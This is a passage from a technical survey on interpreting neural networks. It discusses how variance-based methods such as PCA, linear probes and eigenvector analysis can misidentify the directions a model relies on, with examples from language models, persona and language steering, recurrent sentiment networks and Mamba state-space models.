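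The number of components kept doesn't change the first one, but it does affect how to interpret the percentages of variance. In GPT-2, the first component and the next 64 together account for about 98% of the variance, but those 64 leave out 54% of the variance outside the first component. This omission probably explains much of the damage in Salfati's experiment, where GPT-2 predicted text very badly with 64 components and 99% of the variance.

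### A component with over 90% of the variance

In Pythia-160M, the first component accounts for 5% of the variance of the embeddings, 21% after layer 1 and 59% after layer 2. From layer 3 to layer 7 it accounts for 91 to 93%, and the second component accounts for less than 1%. In untrained copies of the model, the first component never accounted for more than about 5%, so training creates this pattern.

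The component almost purely measures the activation's length, with a correlation above 0.999 in Pythia-1.4B. It comes from massive activations, which early MLP layers write at a few positions and later attention heads use as attention sinks. Cancedda traced the same kind of mechanism in Llama 2. Image models can have such a component too. In one layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, the first component held 96% of the variance, compared with about 4% in a version with extra "register" tokens, which give the model somewhere else to store these large values.

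A direction like this carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topic on the activations of eight models. The classifiers averaged 79 to 86% accuracy with the full activation and 38 to 40% with the first principal component alone, not far above guessing. Removing that component changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

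The language model, however, can't do without it. The table below gives the loss in predicting the next token after different replacements in the middle layer. A rise of 0.69 doubles perplexity.

| Loss | Intact | First component set to its overall mean | First component set to its mean at that position | Second component set to its overall mean | Random direction set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
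| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

In all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested, removing the first component, which has the most variance, did the most damage. But the components' effects were not proportional to their variance. In Pythia-160M, the first component has about 130 times the variance of the second but only ten times the effect on the loss, and removing the second component from Gemma-2-9B improved its predictions.

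The third column of losses shows the effect of replacing the component with its average at the same position in other texts. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, this barely raises the loss. The large value has to be present, but it hardly matters which text it came from. This agrees with the earlier finding by Braun and colleagues that swapping in another text's value had no effect after the first position. Such a component cannot explain why a model predicts one word rather than another. In Qwen, the same replacement raises the loss considerably, perhaps because its large values appear at positions that differ between texts.

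Delisle and Tan also removed the component at its source, the output of one early MLP layer in Llama. This raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, while removing a random direction had no effect. Putting the component back in the middle layer only lowered the loss to 10.82, so the layers in between must have relied on it. Attention sinks are one reason, and normalization, which rescales the whole activation by its size, may be another.

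A further experiment distinguishes between damaging a model's performance and controlling its decisions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often rank these directions by how much the loss rises when they remove each one. Delisle and Tan took the top 50 from such a ranking and chose the five that best controlled whether a model preferred "is" or "are". They replaced the strengths of these five with the values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They counted an edit as successful if it switched the verb and a similar edit based on an irrelevant noun did not.

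The success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. Many of the top 50 directions partly overlapped with the first principal component. When the researchers excluded those and ranked again, success rose to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen. These rates are modest, and neither ranking worked in Pythia-160M, but they show that the directions whose removal does the most harm need not be the ones that determine the model's choice. In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component is less dominant, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking.

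A large first component also distorts the usual score for how well a sparse autoencoder works. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the total is

$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{rest}},$$

where $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. For Qwen, $w_1$ is 99.89%. Autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance had missed 33% of what lay outside the first component.

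### A small problem that fits into a few components

Some networks do rely on their leading components. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. They projected a layer's activations onto the first $k$ components, set the rest to zero, and ran the remaining layers. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together.

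The components were also easy to interpret. In the first three, the vectors for successive proton or neutron numbers formed a helix. Wave-like shapes such as this may be artifacts, because PCA can produce them from smooth data in which nothing oscillates. Kitouni and colleagues reply that noise would not explain some of the structure in their components, such as a split between even and odd numbers. Their experiments on the helix provide better evidence. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount. Increasing its radius sharpened the curves in the predictions, probably as a known term of the standard physical formula does.

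This case is about as favourable to PCA as possible. There are only two inputs, and binding energy grows roughly in proportion to the total number of protons and neutrons, so the quantity that varies most across the data also matters most for the answer. Getting this broad trend right also reduces the average error more than small corrections do. A language model, by contrast, has to represent thousands of things that have nothing to do with the next word.

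### Choosing data in which the right thing varies

Researchers can make a language model more like the nuclear example by controlling what differs between the inputs. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this to study the characters, or personas, that chat models can adopt. They instructed three models to play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and asked the same 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions, which produced 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations over all tokens in the remaining responses and ran PCA on the 377 to 463 role vectors. There are more vectors than roles because they averaged separately the responses that played a role fully and those that played it only partly.

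Averaging changes the ranking in a predictable way. Let $B$ be the covariance that comes from differences between roles and $N$ the covariance from everything else. PCA on single responses ranks the eigenvectors of $B + N$. If each vector is instead the average of $n$ independent responses, PCA ranks the eigenvectors of

$$B + \frac{1}{n}N.$$

Suppose role produces a variance of 1 along one direction and subject matter produces a variance of 100 along another. The first principal component of single responses is then the subject-matter direction. Averaging 1,200 responses reduces the subject-matter variance to 0.08, so the role direction becomes the first component. Asking every role the same questions removes still more of $N$. On ordinary conversations, the components that explained 70% of the differences between roles accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variance.

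In all three models, the first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as evaluators and consultants at the other. Part of this contrast may come from the design, because in the partly played roles the model still called itself an AI. But the method did not guarantee where the model's default behaviour would fall, because Lu and colleagues left it out of the PCA and projected it onto the components afterwards. It fell almost at the very end of the first component and well inside the range on the next nine.

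For the causal tests, Lu and colleagues mainly used a slightly different direction, the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layers, which means the two were less than 45 degrees apart. That is very close for vectors with thousands of dimensions, and Lu and colleagues report that both directions worked equally well. Adding the vector at a middle layer made the models behave more like the default assistant. Subtracting it made them more likely to identify as the character they were playing, and subtracting larger amounts often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Keeping activations within a normal range along this direction reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. They recommend the difference of averages for other models, since the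 first component might capture something else there.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, also decided in advance what should vary. He gave seven models pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages, such as English and Chinese, recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, and ran PCA. He then selected whichever of the first 150 components best separated the languages, rather than using the first. He measured separation with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two languages' averages divided by the spread within each language.

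The difference between this choice and a ranking by variance is easy to write down. With equally many sentences in each language, a component has variance

$$s^2 + \frac{\delta^2}{4},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance within each language and $\delta$ is the gap between them. Ranking by variance rewards both terms, while Cohen's $d = \delta/s$ rewards the second and penalises the first. A component with a huge spread inside each language and no gap would come high in the PCA ranking and last in Srivastav's. Variance only determines which 150 candidates he considers.

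In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering with the chosen component at five times the average gap raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts to 99.4%. A random direction of the same length raised it to 2.7%. Steering in the opposite direction cut the share of Chinese from 89% to 0.1%, while a random push cut it to 86.6%. Four larger models from different developers also switched languages completely in both directions for at least one combination of layer and strength. In Qwen, pushes along the component controlled the language of replies about twice as often as pushes of the same size along the difference between the two languages' average activations.

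Removing the component had a much weaker effect. In the early and middle layers, Qwen kept answering in Chinese almost as often as before. The share of Chinese answers fell sharply only in the last layer, to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the component is part of a broader representation of language. The two interventions also differ in size. Ablation sets the component to its mean over both languages, which moves a Chinese activation by half the gap between the languages on average. Steering at strength 5 moves it by five times the gap, well outside the usual range. Some successful settings moved it by only one gap, so extreme shifts can't explain all the success of steering.

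Changing the language had side effects too. On 200 school science questions, a moderate push made Qwen reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, largely because some replies were no longer in the required format. With a strong push, Qwen used Chinese every time but gave no valid answers.

### Equally necessary features with unequal variance

None of these experiments shows how much variance a feature should have if the network depends on it, because nobody knows how necessary each feature is in a real language model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, solved this problem by training networks on tasks designed to make several features equally necessary.

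In the simplest task, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were statistically independent, and the trained network reported both perfectly on new examples. To measure how strongly the network represented each feature, the researchers used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value, and recorded the share of variance explained.

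The easy feature took up far more of the variance. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly, and the hard feature was nearly invisible. Anyone who relied on the plot would have concluded that the network's computation was much simpler than it was.

Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, the gap shrank. It disappeared only when they also counted the variance that came from any pattern of the four relevant inputs. A network can reach the same answer through many different intermediate steps, and some of the variance comes from those steps.

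Rare features also took up less variance than common ones, partly because a feature's variance depends on how often it is present. A feature that moves the activation by a distance $g$ and is present in a fraction $q$ of the inputs has variance $q(1-q)g^2$. This is $0.25g^2$ for a feature present in half the inputs and $0.09g^2$ for one present in a tenth of them, even if the network represents both equally strongly. In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in its output tended to take up more variance, as did features with more possible values. Image classifiers with residual connections were one exception to the general preference for easy features. In one task, they represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster.

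The regression alone can't show that the network uses these directions, so Lampinen and colleagues tested this in one of the trained networks. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activations the regression predicted with the feature present and with it absent. They then shifted each test example's activation by positive or negative multiples of this difference vector and ran the rest of the network. Large enough shifts along the easy feature's vector flipped every answer about the easy feature and no answers about the hard one. Smaller shifts along the hard feature's vector were enough to flip every answer about the hard feature, and only extremely large ones changed answers about the easy feature.

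Both features can be equally necessary even if their variances differ greatly. The last layer multiplies the change each feature makes in the activation by a readout weight. Suppose the easy feature moves the activation by 10 and has a weight of 1, while the hard feature moves it by 1 and has a weight of 10. Each then changes its own output by 10. If each is present half the time, their variances are 25 and 0.25, so the easy feature has 99% of their combined variance, and flipping the hard feature takes a push only a tenth as long. The variances could be the same if one feature were useful and the other irrelevant, which is why methods such as Principal Relevant Component Analysis also take the output into account.

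Lampinen and colleagues also tried keeping only the leading components. With two, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature, but its output for the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell before accuracy on the hard one. Simplifying this network based on variance would therefore remove one of its two abilities and leave the other intact. The same could happen in a larger model whose harder abilities matter only on unusual inputs.

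A feature with more variance can have more influence on models trained on a network's activations, even if it may not have more influence on the network itself. The researchers trained new classifiers on these activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature.

### Low variance is no better a guide

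Looking for important directions at the bottom of the variance ranking would be the wrong response to these results. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how a common method, linear probing, picks out low-variance directions by accident. A linear probe is a regression that predicts a quantity, such as a person's year of birth, from a network's activations. Its weights define a direction, but the network does not necessarily use that direction.

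Principal components are uncorrelated, so the regression can set the weight on each one separately. With $n$ examples, the weight on a component with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the component's covariance with the target and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda = 0$, and ridge regression uses a positive value. Even if a component has nothing to do with the target, $c$ will not be exactly zero in a finite sample. It will typically be about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target, so the ordinary weight is about

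$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}.$$

The less a component varies, the larger the weight it gets from pure noise. The penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator above $\lambda/n$.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". They fitted probes to the activation at the end of the name. To test a direction, they took two people and replaced the component of the first person's activation along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth year, its predicted decade should change to the second person's. As a reference, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which trains a direction using only the results of such swaps.

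| Direction | Variance along it | Error in predicting birth year | Error in the decade after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.021 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 3.83 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 8.28 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The errors are mean squared errors. The last error is also 13.7 without any swap, so the direction from ordinary regression had no measurable effect, although it gave the best predictions on the data used to fit it. Most of its weight was on components whose values made no difference to the output. Even when the researchers ran DAS on combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights, it found no direction that steered the model. The ridge direction was only 26 degrees from the DAS direction. Emneby and colleagues picked the penalty that gave the best swaps, so this probe depended partly on causal data, but they fitted each candidate only to predict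 birth year.

Testing a probe on new examples does not always catch the problem. It did in Llama, where the error of ordinary regression rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on unseen prompts. But in a small transformer that predicts sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states, ordinary regression predicted the probabilities of those states very well even on new sequences, and steering with it still failed. When the researchers fitted the regression to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, which leaves no sampling noise, over 90% of its weight lay on one component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$.

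The directions that affected Llama's predicted decade were not near the top of the variance ranking either. The first principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, but the ridge probe gave it little weight. Even the DAS direction left about half of the original error, so a single direction gives only partial control over the predicted decade.

Swaps along the low-variance direction failed partly because they changed the activations so little. Activations for two randomly chosen people typically differ by about 0.2 along a direction with variance 0.021, and by about 4 along the DAS direction. The output would have to be roughly 20 times as sensitive to the low-variance direction for swaps along the two to have the same effect. The readout in Lampinen and colleagues' network did compensate for the hard feature's small variance in this way, but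 nothing in Llama seems to do so for the direction that ordinary regression found.

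## Eigenvectors of recurrent connections and state transitions

A direction with little variance can still matter if later processing amplifies it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights each time, so the amplification can build up over several steps. Researchers usually study this by finding the eigenvectors of the matrix that turns one state of the network into the next.

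### What an eigenvalue means over time

The simplest model is

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t),$$

where $x$ is the state, the vector of activations that the network carries forward, and $A$ is the state-transition matrix. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ together form a mode. Since $k$ steps multiply a mode by $\lambda^k$, it decays if $|\lambda|$ is below one, persists if $\lambda$ is one, and grows if $|\lambda|$ is above one. A negative eigenvalue makes it change sign at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate, which appears as an oscillation.

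The time constant

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\left|\ln|\lambda|\right|}$$

is the number of steps a decaying mode takes to shrink to 37% of its size. It is about 9.5 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and 1,000 steps for 0.999. After 175 steps, the first mode has shrunk by a factor of 100 million, while the second keeps 84% of its size. This is the usual reason for treating the slowest mode as the decisive one: a decision at the end of a long input can depend only on what has survived until then.

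Survival is only one of three things that matter, however. The eigenvectors defined so far are right eigenvectors, $A r_a = \lambda_a r_a$. Each eigenvalue also has a left eigenvector, which satisfies $\ell_a^\top A = \lambda_a \ell_a^\top$, and one can scale the two so that $\ell_a^\top r_a = 1$. If an input adds the vector $b$ to the state and the readout has weights $c$, the effect on the output $k$ steps later is

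$$c^\top A^k b = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(c^\top r_a)(\ell_a^\top b).$$

The left eigenvector determines how strongly the input excites the mode, and the right eigenvector determines how much the mode changes the output. A very slow mode has no effect on the output if the input does not excite it or if its right eigenvector is perpendicular to the readout weights.

### A slow mode that counts words

Most recurrent networks are nonlinear, so no single matrix describes them. One can still approximate the network near a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that hardly changes when there is no input. If $F$ is the network's update rule, small deviations from $h^*$ follow

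$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t,$$

where $J^{\text{rec}}$ and $J^{\text{inp}}$ are the Jacobians of $F$ with respect to the state and the input. The eigenvalues of $J^{\text{rec}}$ then play the role of those of $A$.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this method to four kinds of recurrent network they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it remembers, trained on Yelp reviews. Starting from states that the network visits in normal use, they searched for states that minimise $\|h - F(h, 0)\|^2$ and found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay along a curve, forming a line attractor. Without input, the state settles onto the line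 and stays there, so its position along the line can store a running total.

The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of a review the slowest mode keeps roughly 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two each keep about 17%.

The other two factors also favoured the slowest mode. Positive and negative words excited it in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly excited it. Its right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points, which was aligned with the readout weights. The network was largely counting positive and negative words, and its leading eigenvectors showed how it added them up and how the total reached the output.

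The linear approximation is good for one step, with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulate. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with its linearized version, classification became much worse. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the task needs little nonlinearity. Counting words also cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". This may affect few reviews, since the gated networks beat a word-count classifier by about two percentage points on Yelp and lost to it on IMDB film reviews. The researchers did not ablate the slow mode in the full network, so the evidence that it drives the decision comes from the linear approximation and the mode's alignment with the readout.

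### Activity that grows although every mode decays

The same reasoning can fail badly in a network with only two units:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4, so both modes decay quickly. Yet an input of 1 to the second unit becomes an activation of 10 in the first unit after one step, and the first unit takes seven steps to fall below 1 again.

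| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The right eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-100, 1)$, which lie within 0.6 degrees of the same line. To represent the input $(0, 1)$, one has to add 100 times the first to the second, so that two large components cancel in unit 1. They decay at different rates, the cancellation stops working, and the activation of unit 1 is

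$$x_1(k) = 100\,(0.5^k - 0.4^k).$$

This is non-normal amplification. It requires eigenvectors that are not at right angles, because perpendicular components cannot cancel.

Which unit looks more influential depends on whether one uses the right or left leading eigenvector. The right eigenvector, $(1, 0)$, lies entirely on unit 1, while the left eigenvector, $(1, 100)$, lies almost entirely on unit 2. If the output is unit 1's activation, the left eigenvector is the better guide, since a push to unit 2 has up to ten times the effect of the same push to unit 1. If the output is unit 2's activation, the leading mode has no effect on it, because the mode's right eigenvector is zero at unit 2.

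Replacing the 10 with a zero would remove the amplification completely without changing either eigenvalue. Tarnowski (2020), in *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks*, analysed the same effect in a large model with excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of others, and inhibitory neurons, which lower it. Because excitation and inhibition balance at every neuron in this model, strengthening the average connections does not change the eigenvalues, but past a critical strength, a typical disturbance grows before it fades.

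*Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (Hennequin, Vogels and Gerstner, 2012) separates this kind of amplification from the build-up of activity in slow modes. It uses the Schur decomposition, which rewrites any square matrix as a triangular matrix in perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues are on the diagonal, and the other entries are one-way connections between the directions. The two-unit matrix already has this form, with the 10 as a one-way connection from unit 2 to unit 1. In large random networks, Hennequin and colleagues found that non-normal amplification was weak unless the network also had slow modes. Strong, fast amplification needed more organised connections.

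### Testing for amplification

Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, use a simple test for networks that run in continuous time,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + Jr,$$

where $r$ is the vector of activations and $J$ contains the connections. The length of $r$ changes at the relative rate

$$\frac{1}{\|r\|}\frac{d\|r\|}{dt} = \frac{r^\top (J_S - I)\,r}{\|r\|^2}, \qquad J_S = \frac{J + J^\top}{2}.$$

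Only the symmetric part $J_S$ appears, because the rest of $J$ turns the vector without changing its length. The rate is highest when $r$ points along the leading eigenvector of $J_S$, where it equals the largest eigenvalue of $J_S$ minus one. Some inputs therefore grow at first if and only if that eigenvalue is above one. If $J$ is the two-unit matrix, its largest eigenvalue is 0.5, so the network is stable, but the largest eigenvalue of $J_S$ is 5.45, so some inputs still grow at first.

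In a network with independent random connections of variance $g^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units, the eigenvalues of $J$ fill a disc of radius $g$, while those of $J_S$ reach $\sqrt2\,g$. The network is stable when $g$ is below 1 and can amplify when $g$ is above about 0.71. $J$ is non-normal even when $g$ is too small for amplification, so non-normality alone does not guarantee it.

For discrete steps, $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$, the right test is whether the largest singular value of $A$ is above one. In the earlier two-unit example, it is about 10.02. The test based on the symmetric part does not carry over directly. For example, the matrix with 1.5 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1.5, 0)$, which is longer, although the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is only 0.75.

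To find which inputs a network amplifies, Bondanelli and Ostojic take the SVD of the matrix that maps the initial state to the state at a later time $t$. In discrete time, this matrix is $A^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps. In the example with $k = 1$, the leading input direction is almost exactly unit 2 and the leading output direction is almost exactly unit 1. This corrects the misleading result from the right eigenvector, but it depends on the choice of $k$ and still doesn't account for the readout.

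### Measuring a unit's influence on a decision

*How to find decision makers in neural circuits?* (Koulakov, Rinberg and Tsigankov, 2004), a theoretical paper on brain circuits, presents a measure that includes the readout. It considers linear networks whose output $y$ passes through a threshold, so that the decision is "yes" if $y$ is positive. The paper points out that correlation with the decision is a poor measure of influence. For example, the activity of a typist's finger muscles matches the decision about what to write perfectly, even though the fingers did not make that decision.

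They define the influence of unit $n$ as

$$D_n = s_n^2\,\frac{\partial\,\sigma^2(y)}{\partial\,s_n^2},$$

where $s_n^2$ is the variance of the random noise that arises in the unit and $\sigma^2(y)$ is the variance of the output. In a linear network, this is the noise variance times the total squared effect of the noise on the output, so it resembles the rule that multiplies an activation's variance by its squared readout weight. A unit with two separate routes to the output, each of strength one, has twice the effect of a unit with one route, and therefore four times the influence.

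In a network with loops, noise can reach the output at many different times, and the calculation needs eigenvectors. Koulakov and colleagues use the continuous-time model $dx/dt = -Mx + \text{noise}$, in which the slow modes are those with *small* eigenvalues. Suppose $M$ is symmetric, with eigenvectors $\xi_\alpha$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_\alpha$, and the output is unit $i$. A pulse of noise in unit $n$ changes the output after a time $s$ by

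$$g(s) = \sum_\alpha \xi_{i\alpha}\,\xi_{n\alpha}\,e^{-\lambda_\alpha s}.$$

Each term contains the mode's entry at the source and its entry at the output. The variance of the output depends on the square of $g$, so every mode is multiplied by every other:

$$D_n = s_n^2\int_0^\infty g(s)^2\,ds = s_n^2 \sum_{\alpha,\beta} \frac{\xi_{i\alpha}\,\xi_{n\alpha}\,\xi_{i\beta}\,\xi_{n\beta}}{\lambda_\alpha + \lambda_\beta}.$$

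This is why the formula contains a product of four eigenvector entries. A unit can influence the output only if at least one eigenvector is nonzero at both the unit and the output. The terms with two different modes can be negative, in which case the modes partly cancel.

The cancellation can be almost complete. Take two equally noisy units with a weak connection in each direction,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

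and let unit 1 be the output. The slowest mode has the eigenvalue 0.9 and the eigenvector $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, which gives the two units the same weight. The full formula gives unit 1 an influence of 0.5025 and unit 2 an influence of 0.0025, about 200 times less. If the connection had a strength of 0.99 instead of 0.1, the slowest eigenvalue would be 0.01 and the influences would be 12.8 and 12.3. The slowest mode is then a good guide, because it lasts so much longer than the other one that there is little left to cancel it.

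For matrices that are not symmetric, the formula also needs the inner products between different left eigenvectors. Koulakov and colleagues suggest that these are usually small enough for the symmetric formula to work approximately. But in the two-unit example of amplification, the left eigenvectors $(1, 100)$ and $(0, 1)$ are nearly parallel. If both units have equal noise and unit 1 is the output, summing the squared responses directly gives unit 2 about 99.4% of the influence.

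The definition also suggests an experiment that does not require knowing the connections. An experimenter injects a randomly varying current into a unit and measures how much decision accuracy falls. A steady current can miss an influential unit if the unit affects the output through two routes of equal strength and opposite sign, because the average effect is then zero. According to Koulakov and colleagues, the random current is most informative when the network is initially right about 84% of the time.

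This measure of influence identifies where the variation behind different decisions arises, which helps explain why two trials ended differently. It can't show which parts the network needs, because a unit that passes on a signal without adding noise has zero influence even if ablating it would cut the only route to the output.

### Outputs from small components

In the sentiment networks, the readout weights pointed along the directions in which the state varied most. Training does not always produce this arrangement. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found that it depends strongly on the size of the output weights. They write the output as

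$$z = w_{\text{out}}^\top x = \rho\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|\,\|x\|,$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the output weights and the state. The task fixes the size of $z$. The need for stable activity keeps the state $x$ from becoming very small, so if the output weights are large, $\rho$ has to be small. The large components of the state must then be nearly perpendicular to the output weights. Schuessler and colleagues call such networks oblique, and they call networks aligned when the output comes from the large components.

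In one task, based on an experiment with cycling movements, the network had to produce two outputs that together traced a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a signal at the start. The researchers trained one network with small output weights and one with large ones, then tried to reconstruct each network's output from the leading principal components of its state.

| | Small output weights (aligned) | Large output weights (oblique) |
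|---|---|---|
| Components that hold 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the output explained by two components | 99% | 0.5% |

The oblique network needed eight components to explain more than 90% of its output. Its two leading components rotated in the same direction for both signals, while the outputs rotated in opposite directions, so looking only at the leading components would have missed the difference in direction that the task required.

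The pattern held across five neuroscience tasks, with five networks for each combination of task and output weight size. Large output weights increased the number of components needed to reconstruct the output much more than the number needed to describe the state. Oblique networks also differed more from each other, because the output placed fewer constraints on the rest of their activity. These results depended on adding noise during training. Without it, training with large output weights could produce unstable solutions that were neither aligned nor oblique.

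The readout is linear, so a small contribution from the leading components means they have little effect on the output at that moment. But they could still affect later outputs by changing the small components through the recurrent connections. Testing this would require removing the leading components during the task and letting the network continue.

### Different eigenvalues for the same task

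Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with different eigenvalue distributions solved the same task, which is evidence against the idea that eigenvalues determine what a network computes. Jarne trained small networks, mostly with 50 units, to combine pulses at two inputs, with more than 20 networks for each task and type of starting weights. The tasks were AND (the output had to rise only if both inputs received a pulse), OR, XOR (exactly one pulse) and a flip-flop, which remembers which input received the last pulse.

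Many trained networks had eigenvalues above one. In a linear network, the corresponding modes would grow without limit. Here, each unit passes its total input through the tanh function, which never exceeds one, so the activity stops growing and either settles at a constant level or oscillates. The eigenvalues still help to explain this behaviour, since complex eigenvalues go with oscillations. But they describe the network only near its resting state, and a growing mode soon moves the network away from that state.

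### Language models with a linear state

Some recent language models use a recurrence that is linear in the state, which makes the eigenvalues much easier to interpret. The best known of these state-space models is Mamba. Each of its layers updates a state $h$ by

$$h_t = \bar A_t\,h_{t-1} + \bar B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t, \qquad \bar A_t = \operatorname{diag}\left(e^{-\alpha_i \Delta_t}\right).$$

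The positive numbers $\alpha_i$ are fixed after training, while the time step $\Delta_t$ depends on the current token. Because $\bar A_t$ is diagonal, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and each eigenvector points along a single coordinate of the state. Non-normal amplification therefore cannot occur within the state.

Over a stretch of text, coordinate $i$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\alpha_i \sum \Delta_t}$ of its earlier value. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) notes that stability requires the eigenvalues to stay below one on average, so information from distant tokens fades. How fast it fades depends on the time steps $\Delta_t$ as well as the fixed numbers $\alpha_i$. With $\alpha_i = 1$, almost nothing is left after 100 tokens if the time step is 0.1, but about 90% is left if it is 0.001. *Sessa* (2026) concludes that Mamba can keep information for long only if the time step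 stays close to zero throughout the interval.

Published spectra of Mamba often show $e^{-\alpha_i}$, the amount retained when the time step is exactly one. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports that two layers whose time steps were good predictors of how long people spend on a word also had distinctive eigenvalues of this kind. This correlation with human behaviour isn't evidence that those layers matter more for the model's output.

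Changing the eigenvalues and measuring the result gives better evidence. The clearest case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A network can solve it with a single number that changes sign at each 1 and stays the same at each 0, which requires eigenvalues of −1 and 1. Mamba's eigenvalues are always positive. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) compared versions of Mamba and DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model, with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and between −1 and 1. After training on strings of 3 to 40 symbols, the versions with the wider range fully solved parity on strings of up to 256 symbols. The improvement came from allowing negative eigenvalues, which a ranking by absolute size would not distinguish from positive ones.

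In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed the eigenvalues of trained Mamba models. These models predict text very badly when it is much longer than the passages they were trained on. The researchers attribute this to eigenvalues close to zero or one, which can make the state shrink or grow too much. They used 20 text samples to fit one scaling factor per layer for the transition matrix, and compared this with an earlier method that scales the time step. The table gives perplexity on books from the PG19 collection.

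| Model | Tokens | Original | Time step scaled | Transition matrix scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4 billion parameters | 16,000 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| | 64,000 | 444 | 1,648 | 19.1 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 16,000 | 91.4 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| | 64,000 | 509 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion parameters | 16,000 | 116 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| | 64,000 | 1,479 | 27.5 | 4.7 |

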